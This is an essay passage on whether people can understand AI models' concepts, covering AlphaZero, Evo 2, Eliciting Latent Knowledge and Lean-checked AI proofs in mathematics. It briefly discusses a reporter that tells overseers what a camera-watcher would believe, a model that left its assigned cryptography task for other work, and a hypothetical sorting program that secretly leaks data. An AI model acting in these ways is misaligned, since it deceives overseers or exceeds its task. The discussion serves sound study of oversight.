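In 12 of the positions where the probe's errors were largest, it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The formula can leave out this threat because another part of Stockfish plays out the captures. AlphaZero's network has no such support, so it has to account for the threat itself. The probe had been fitted to imitate Stockfish, but in these positions it reflected what AlphaZero's network represented.

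Probes depend on labels, which are a kind of bilingual text. A probe also shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers would like to change one concept and leave everything else alone, but this is seldom possible in chess. For example, a queen that shields its king from attack can't move out of danger without exposing the king.

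### Concepts that nobody had labelled

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts for which no labels exist. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's representations, and used the program's own search in place of human labels:

1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Ideas that matter in these positions are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late.
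2. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones that it had also explored.
3. They looked for a direction v along which the preferred continuation scores at least as high as the worse ones at every step, and which uses as few of the numbers as possible.

In symbols, they made Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible subject to

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t,

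where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the representations t moves into the preferred and the worse continuation, and the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up". If one number in the representation stays higher throughout the preferred continuation while the others go up and down, v needs only that number. For plans that prevent something, the inequality points the other way.

Many directions found this way are useless, because they fit only a single position or represent an idea that people already have. The researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

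The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games, and measured how well each set of representations could reproduce the direction v. They kept a concept only if the representations from AlphaZero's games consistently reproduced v better, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both filters.

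"New" therefore means only that a sample of human games expresses the concept less well than a sample of AlphaZero's games. A grandmaster may still know ideas that rarely appear in games. The comparison also takes place inside a network that learned from AlphaZero's games, which may bias it in their favour. Some evidence suggests that the difference is real. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games covered 7,857, even though the human board positions themselves were slightly more varied.

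The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also tested whether the network uses such directions. Pushing the network's representation along the direction for a familiar strategic theme led it to solve more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence that the network uses a direction than a probe can give, though it comes from known concepts, not the new ones.

### Lessons for four grandmasters

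The researchers then tried to teach the new concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. The grandmasters' individual results are anonymous.

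| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats to the grandmaster's square. The bishop ends up in the same place, but the pawn move has cost Black's king some of its shelter. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson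 and two of four afterwards.

This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think this less likely with experts who look for surprising moves all the time. They did run such a comparison with the machine students, which learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random ones, but nobody knows whether the same is true of people. The final puzzles may also have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move, and some grandmasters mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

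A grandmaster studying one of the concepts that did not carry over found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. AlphaZero was gaining space while behind in material and leaving its king less protected than most people would. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero makes such choices because its goals and limits differ from a person's. A human player who is winning tends to simplify the position, because time and energy are short and a complicated position invites mistakes, while AlphaZero has no reason to hurry. Even in a world as small as chess, where both sides know all the rules, different goals and limits seem to lead to different concepts.

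Nobody has a satisfactory description of the concept with the bishop either. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. They found statistical links between this concept and human ones, such as controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links only show which familiar ideas it is related to. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was from examples, without a verbal explanation.

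### Known biology as a crib

People can't read a genome the way chess players read a board, although it is written in only four letters. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used the model's representations to classify mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Given one mutation that disables the gene and one that does not, their classifier ranks the two correctly about 95 per cent of the time. They compared Evo 2 with other programs and not with people, but no one could rank the mutations by looking at the letters.

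Biologists know a lot about what DNA contains, and they can use that knowledge to interpret a genome model. One method is to change a single letter and measure how much the model's probability for the sequence falls. Changes to the three letters that mark the start of a gene have a large effect. After that, the effect follows a three-letter pattern, in which changes to the third letter matter least. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, and changing the third often makes no difference to the protein. Evo 2 learned this pattern without any labels that show where genes are. Someone who knew no biology could notice the pattern, much as Rafinesque noticed that the Maya never wrote more than four dots together, but would not know that it was related to proteins.

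To find concepts inside the model, the researchers trained a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each representation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … .

The d's are the directions, b is a constant, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. At any point in the DNA, nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. Training adjusts the directions until the sums reproduce the original representations as closely as possible, without using biological labels.

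The labels come in afterwards. To find a feature for genes, for example, the researchers take stretches of DNA that biologists have marked as genes and look for features that are more active there than elsewhere. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, which describes the company's part in the work, adds a score for how well a feature fits an annotation. Suppose that 80 per cent of a feature's activity falls inside known genes, and that the feature picks out 6 of 10 genes. A standard way to combine the two figures is

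2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.69.

A feature that is active everywhere would find every gene but score badly on the first figure.

Some of the matches concern the structure of human genes. Coding stretches in these genes alternate with introns, which cells cut out before making a protein.

| Feature | Where it is most active |
|---|---|
| 15680 | Coding stretches |
| 28339 | Introns |
| 1050 | The first letters after an intron |
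| 25666 | The last letter before an intron |

Brixi and colleagues also found features for common shapes in proteins, although Evo 2 learned only from DNA. They then used the gene features successfully to mark genes in the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. This is good evidence that Evo 2 had not just memorised where human genes are, though the mammoth's genes are much like those of its living relatives.

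### A label that almost fits

Feature 19746 shows how a crib can mislead. It is active on prophages, viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, so "prophage" seems a good label. It is also active where bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences as a kind of immune memory. This still fits the label, because the pieces come from viruses.

The researchers then replaced the stored pieces of viral DNA with scrambled letters, and the feature remained active, so it must also respond to the surroundings in which viral DNA normally occurs. Viral DNA and its usual surroundings nearly always appear together, like the rabbits and rabbit parts in Quine's example. Quine's linguist could not separate rabbits from their parts, but the researchers could separate viral DNA from its surroundings because they could write DNA that does not exist in nature.

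The feature was also active in places that a standard program had not marked as viral, some of which contained genes typical of prophages. These could be undiscovered prophages or mistakes. *LAMBDA*, a 2026 benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on a wider range of genomes. In some it picked out the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places, so its label is only roughly right. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained for the task on top of Evo 2.

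### Features that match nothing known

The method starts with a known annotation and looks for a feature that matches it, so it can't show how much of Evo 2 matches nothing known. The features are numbered past 28,000, and Brixi and colleagues describe only a small fraction of them. They expect many of the rest to represent more complex biological patterns.

Later studies have added more cribs. *Decode-gLM* reports more than 100 known annotations in another genome model, and *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that Evo 2's features were easier to interpret than its raw embeddings in 42 of 55 tests. But these figures count known concepts that researchers could find in a model. To measure how much of the model is foreign to biology, researchers would have to start with its features and count those that match no known concept.

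Even a complete count of unmatched features would be hard to interpret. Goodfire warns that sparse autoencoders tend to break a smooth curve into many small pieces. In a language model, it found a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The autoencoder had split this curve into 23 features with labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'" and "legal opinion party labels", none of them about rhyme. A feature that matches nothing in biology may likewise be a fragment of something familiar. Goodfire also found that a genome model arranges species on a curved surface that reflects the tree of life, a structure that no single direction could represent.

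The closest thing to a discovery comes from a different model, trained on chemical marks and other information that affects how cells use DNA. Goodfire reports that one clean curve in this model revealed a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. If the biomarkers hold up in new groups of patients, people will have learned a new concept from a model. Biologists could check it more easily than Schut's team could in chess, because each patient either has the disease or doesn't. The researchers were still guided by a human concept, since they knew which disease they were looking for. No unmatched feature in Evo 2 has yet clearly led to a verified discovery.

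### Clear, confused or alien

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, has a conjecture about how models' concepts change as the models improve. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), stressing that this was his own interpretation of Olah's views. On this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the right concepts and form muddled ones instead. Concepts become clearer as models approach human ability, and beyond that level they are "still crisp but now quite alien".

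Olah's evidence was that better image networks seemed easier to interpret than weaker ones, which supports the rising part of the curve. The part beyond human level was a guess in 2019.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a superintelligence studying a falling apple, sees no such middle range where AI systems are easier to understand. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he argued that AI systems already think in utterly alien terms. He thought the contents of a language model such as GPT-3 would probably not translate well into human thought, even if we could see past the numbers.

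AlphaZero is a strong counterexample to the broadest version of this claim. It learned nothing from people, yet simple probes can read many human chess concepts from its network. But McGrath's team found those concepts by looking for them, which doesn't show that the rest of the network represents human concepts too. The narrower claim that much of the rest is alien remains open for both AlphaZero and Evo 2.

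The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in California, explained why this matters in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. To extract this knowledge, its owners could train a second program, called a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond from the AI's representations, using cases in which people know the answer.

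A reporter could pass this training either by translating what the AI knows or by working out what a person watching the camera would believe and giving that as its answer. The second method is the dangerous kind of rival translation because it matches the first in every case that people can label correctly and differs only when the camera footage is misleading.

The report also describes a difficulty it calls ontology mismatch. The AI may describe the vault in terms of a better physics in which nothing corresponds to "diamond", and it is then unclear what a faithful translation would be. The natural latents theorem may help, but only for concepts that meet its conditions.

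McGrath's chess probe was a very small reporter, trained to repeat Stockfish's evaluation. Its mistakes about the queens occurred where Stockfish's formula didn't account for a threat and the probe reflected AlphaZero's network instead. A simple reporter may therefore sometimes translate because it is too weak to imitate the flaws in the evaluations it was trained on. That is a reason to keep reporters simple, but twelve chess positions don't show that simplicity will always work. Imitating a person may also be simpler than translating when the AI's concepts are very different from ours.

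### Agreement with people as ability grows

If Olah is right, a model's agreement with people should rise as it improves, then fall once it passes human level. AlphaZero's training shows part of this curve. Probe scores for Stockfish's overall evaluation rose steeply and levelled off after about 128,000 steps. For material imbalance (the difference between the two sides' pieces), scores in the later layers fell after about 100,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this concept early in its calculation and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Most human concepts did not disappear as AlphaZero improved, but at least one became harder to find with probes.

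*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared language models with recordings from the brain's language areas at 34 stages of training. The similarity grew as the models learned the rules of language, and was less closely related to their knowledge of the world and ability to reason. As the models got better at predicting the next word, they also became more similar to human brains and behaviour, but this relationship faded once they surpassed human proficiency in language.

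People read less predictable words more slowly, so researchers can use a language model's word probabilities to predict reading times. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that, within several model families, larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. One reason is that large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare names better than people do.

The results for images depend on what researchers measure. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks and found that the more accurate ones relied on parts of the picture that mattered less to people. But Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 vision models and found that as models grew, their behaviour kept getting closer to people's, while their similarity to recordings from the visual system levelled off.

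These measurements fit the first half of Olah's curve and give some support to the second. Agreement with people often rises with ability at first, then levels off or falls, at different points for different measures. The measurements count against both the idea that capable models simply converge on human concepts and the idea that models are alien from the start. But they come from models with particular skills, and surpassing people at predicting the next word is very different from surpassing them at science. Models also don't inevitably become less like people as they become more capable. Fel's group reversed that trend by training networks to attend to the same parts of a picture as people, and those networks also became more accurate.

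A low score also would not show that people can't understand a system. The measurements show how similar a model is to people who have not studied it, whereas the grandmasters may have learned ideas that rarely appear in human games. Similarly, Hubinger attributes the falling part of Olah's curve to the limits of an unaided human reader, and he thinks someone with help from other AI systems might still be able to follow the alien concepts.

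## Help from a stronger mind when its answers can be checked

People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. Someone lost in a maze can test a suggested route by walking it, without knowing how the adviser worked it out. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan, computer scientists at MIT, built a theory of communication on this fact in *Universal Semantic Communication* (2008). They asked whether a limited party can get help from a far stronger one if the two share no language.

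Engineers normally ignore meaning when they study communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which is reasonable when one designer plans both ends of a telephone line. In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan contrasts such systems with "self-designed" ones, like human conversation, which have no central designer.

### Trying every interpreter

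Juba and Sudan also name their two parties Alice and Bob, but their Alice can solve extremely hard computational problems, while their Bob can only carry out calculations that finish in a reasonable time. They exchange strings of ones and zeros, but Bob doesn't know how to put a question to Alice or what her replies mean. Juba and Sudan assume only that some program exists that Bob could run to get correct answers from her. The program would put his questions in a form she responds to and turn her replies into answers. Bob doesn't know which program it is, so he goes through all possible programs until an answer passes a check.

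Suppose he wants a factor of 221 and Alice replies 0100. Here are four possible interpreters.

| Interpreter | Result | Does it divide 221? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the digits as a binary number | 4 | No |
| Read them backwards | 2 | No |
| Exchange 0 and 1 | 11 | No |
| Exchange 0 and 1 and read backwards | 13 | Yes, 221 = 13 × 17 |

Each check takes Bob one division. He doesn't need to know whether Alice writes numbers this way, since 13 is a factor of 221 even if he found it by luck. He could have factored 221 alone, but factoring a 600-digit number with the standard methods would take him far longer than a lifetime, while checking a proposed factor takes a fraction of a second.

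A real interpreter might have to hold a long conversation with Alice, and some of the programs on Bob's list will run forever. Bob therefore starts with the shortest programs and runs each for a short time, then repeats this with more programs and a longer time limit until one succeeds.

The method fails if Bob can't check the answer. Suppose he asks whether the universe is infinite. One interpreter turns Alice's reply into "yes", and another, only slightly longer, turns it into "no". Bob has no reason to stop his search at either, just as a reader of Wilson's sums could swap "true" and "false".

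Bob can sometimes check even a yes-or-no answer. If Alice says, without proof, that White can force a win in some complicated game, Bob can often test her claim despite his limited computing power. He asks random follow-up questions, which she would almost certainly get wrong if the claim were false. Computer scientists discovered around 1990 that this works for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan proved that Bob can get help with the hardest of these problems, and that no method will reliably get him help with problems outside this class.

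### What the search costs

The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length. If the shortest working interpreter is 20 bits long, Bob may have to try about two million programs. If it is 100 bits long, trying all programs of that length at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Most useful programs are thousands of bits long.

Juba and Sudan showed that no cleverer method avoids this slowdown in general. For example, Alice might ignore anyone who doesn't begin with a certain 100-bit password. She still counts as helpful, because a program containing the password would get answers from her, but Bob has to guess it.

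Bob can shorten the search if he knows something about Alice. If he has good reason to think that she counts, or that she prefers simple notation, he can start with the programs that fit. Every ten bits of the interpreter he works out in advance make the search about a thousand times shorter. Minsky's arguments about what all minds have in common would therefore help him, even if they settled only part of the translation.

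Juba and Sudan later worked with Oded Goldreich to extend the theory from answers to goals of any kind. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) explains that they imagine a referee who watches the conversation and judges whether Bob has achieved his goal. Bob can't consult the referee, so he needs a way to predict the verdict, which they call sensing. For example, someone using an unfamiliar printer can see whether the right page comes out. Sensing must never indicate success when Bob has not achieved his goal, and it must indicate success for at least one thing he could do.

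Later work connected this search with online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and finds out after each one whether it was right. This can be much faster than trying interpreters one by one. If Bob has a million candidates and each step is a choice between two options, he can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each time the majority is wrong, he can discard at least half of them, so he will make at most about 20 mistakes. But he has to learn the outcome of every step, and he gets no such feedback on a password until he has guessed all of it.

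The guarantee is limited by the quality of the sensing. If Bob has only a camera, as in the Alignment Research Center's diamond example, he may choose an interpreter that only makes the picture look right.

### What Lean's checker guarantees

Proving a theorem is a goal with excellent sensing, because a program can check a proof step by step. In 2026 AI models proved many theorems that people had failed to prove, and they wrote some of the proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Mathematicians were then in much the same position as Bob, except that they didn't have to search for an interpreter, because people designed Lean and the models learned it from them. Readers of Freudenthal's Lincos, by contrast, would have to guess what its words mean.

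Lean builds mathematics from definitions. It defines adding two natural numbers with two rules: a + 0 is a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it applies these rules:

1. 2 is the number after 1, so 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1.
2. 1 is the number after 0, so 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0.
3. 2 + 0 is 2, so 2 + 1 is 3 and 2 + 2 is 4.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and a few axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. An author can mark a step as missing and carry on, but Lean records this, so people can easily check whether a proof is complete.

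People can skip the proof, but they still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on. Lean's conventions can surprise them. Its natural numbers don't include negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement that (a − b) + b always equals a is therefore false, because (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. It is worse when nothing satisfies a theorem's assumptions. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

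In principle, Bob could ask an alien mathematician for a proof, then search for an interpreter by trying program after program on the reply until Lean accepted the output. He would then know that the theorem was true, but the search would probably take far too long, because the interpreter would have to translate alien mathematics into Lean.

### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method first sorts the list, for example into −8, −3, 1, 2, 7, 9. Starting from −8, we need two others that add up to 8. The outermost pair, −3 and 9, gives 6, which is too small, so we replace −3 with 1. Now 1 and 9 give 10, which is too large, so we replace 9 with 7, and 1 + 7 is 8. With n numbers, this takes up to about n steps for each starting number, or n² in all. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, asks for the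 shortest route between every two places on a map, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n places.

Many computer scientists believed that no method could reduce either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier, whose writer believed this about 3SUM because many people had tried and failed, and because it simply seemed true.

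In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered. The exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constant factors, this saves about 1 per cent of the work for 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, and it would halve the work only on a list of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The result matters because researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

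The problem can be described with two large groups of people, a much smaller number of clubs, and a list of pairs with one person from each group. The goal is to count the clubs each pair has in common. A fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 does this for all possible pairs at once by multiplying two tables of numbers. The new algorithm skips the operations needed only for pairs not on the list. Computer scientists had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, to argue that the clubs problem must be hard. The same conversions now give fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

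An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with no human input. Anthropic showed it to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one part of the argument with known conversions. They also derived a version that answers questions about pairs one at a time, and used it to refute three further conjectures. Anthropic had a model prove the main results in Lean only after the two had finished writing.

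This is good evidence that people understand the argument. Someone who had only copied the proof would struggle to extend it or say which parts could be replaced. Alman and Vassilevska Williams can also explain that Coppersmith's method suits the trick because it is built on an algebraic identity with few terms, which makes unnecessary operations easier to spot. They had tried similar approaches themselves with other identities, without success, and don't yet know whether any of those can work or, if not, why. They used Claude to help write the paper and check details, but they take full responsibility for it.

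### A four-dimensional sphere

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is about when two spaces count as the same. Two spaces have the same topology if some map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some map is also smooth in both directions, with no corners or vertical tangents. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which maps a line to itself. The map is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. The lines are still smoothly equivalent, because y = x is smooth in both directions.

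According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing "exotic" spheres, which have the right topology but can't be matched to the ordinary sphere by any smooth map. There are too many possible maps to try one by one, so mathematicians use invariants, quantities or structures that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If an invariant differs, no smooth map can match the two spaces.

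The main result has a proof in Lean, but that proof uses a different method from the lead paper's. The lead paper uses an invariant built from Khovanov homology, which mathematicians first developed to tell knots apart. The Lean proof counts the solutions, called monopoles, to certain equations to show that one exotic sphere exists. It doesn't cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

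People must still read the Lean statement carefully. If it left out the condition that the space has the topology of a sphere, a four-dimensional doughnut would "disprove" the conjecture. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore first checks whether the statement matches the standard conjecture, with no hidden assumptions.

The lead paper uses some ideas familiar to specialists, including "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined several years before. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, a post on 5 December, Morrison (2026) welcomed the disproof but regretted that nobody had yet proved this version in Lean, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The remark was partly a joke. Morrison had already started a plan for the Lean proof and invited others to improve it and set their own AI systems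 to work on it.

At that point mathematicians knew that the conjecture was false but did not yet understand the argument, since specialists were only beginning to study the papers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had several weeks with their proof before it became public, whereas most topologists had had a day. Topologists may well understand the new arguments just as thoroughly in time, though the Lean proof alone would not require them to.

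### Explaining a machine's proof

Computer scientists had met the same problem on a larger scale in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that addressed 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the model had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems given to it. Many of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in computer science and related fields. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes the mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases.

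Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, with proofs in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow considered it safe to give up the hypothesis, although he had not verified the proof himself. He recommended starting with an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell, who had aimed for a simple argument rather than the fastest algorithm. OpenAI also arranged for three experts to verify and study its proof.

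The abstract of Anthropic's paper *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the result has a Lean proof. The website that hosts the paper has a separate label that reads "Human understanding: some parts".

Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he dreamed of an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. He had not imagined that within five years AI models would find the proofs themselves. His dream assumed that a person would supply the argument, but now an AI model often does.

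The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, now asks authors to show that they understand their work. For the 2027 conference, every paper must come with a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk and appear in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

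The committee's reason, given in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. People who write papers this way probably couldn't explain their results or answer questions, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another. The committee also expected a very large number of submissions, so it limited each author to five. Each of the two previous conferences received about 800 papers, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

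The video is a sensible but imperfect test. If the 99 committee members split up the recordings, each would watch about seven hours, which is manageable. But the committee was worried about authors who can't answer questions, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask any. An author could memorize a clear explanation, perhaps one written by the same AI model that found the proof. The committee describes all its new policies as experiments.

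### Truth, understanding and motives

With a common formal language, people can know that a result is true, provided they have read the statement and definitions correctly. They don't need to trust the system that produced the proof or share any of its concepts.

Being able to check a proof doesn't automatically let people understand the argument. A Lean proof gives them every step, and they can take it apart to see which assumptions it uses. But a list of correct steps may not show which idea makes the proof succeed, or why one approach worked where others had failed. People have to work that out for themselves or get help with it, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did. An explanation from the AI system can help too, but Lean checks only the formal proof.

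A formal proof reveals almost nothing about how the system that wrote it thinks or what it wants. When Bob learned that 13 divides 221, he didn't learn how Alice had calculated it or why she had replied. Two systems with different concepts and opposite goals could write the same Lean proof, and the kernel would accept it from either. A proof may hint at its author's methods, but it usually leaves out most of the search. To find out why Anthropic's model switched from checking cryptography to developing a new algorithm, researchers would have to study its 16 million tokens of output or the network itself, as others did to extract concepts from AlphaZero.

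Motives matter more when a question has several correct answers. The number 221 has only one pair of prime factors, so Alice can give the right answer or withhold it, but she can't choose between right answers. A request for a computer program can have many correct answers. Someone could ask an AI system for a program that sorts lists, along with a Lean proof that it always sorts them correctly. The program could sort correctly and also send copies of the lists to a stranger, unless the theorem ruled this out. The person asking therefore has to think of everything that matters and include it in the theorem.

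For the same reason, people can't simply ask an AI system to prove that it wants what they want. Lean could check such a proof, but somebody would first have to define "what people want" in Lean, and nobody knows how to do that.
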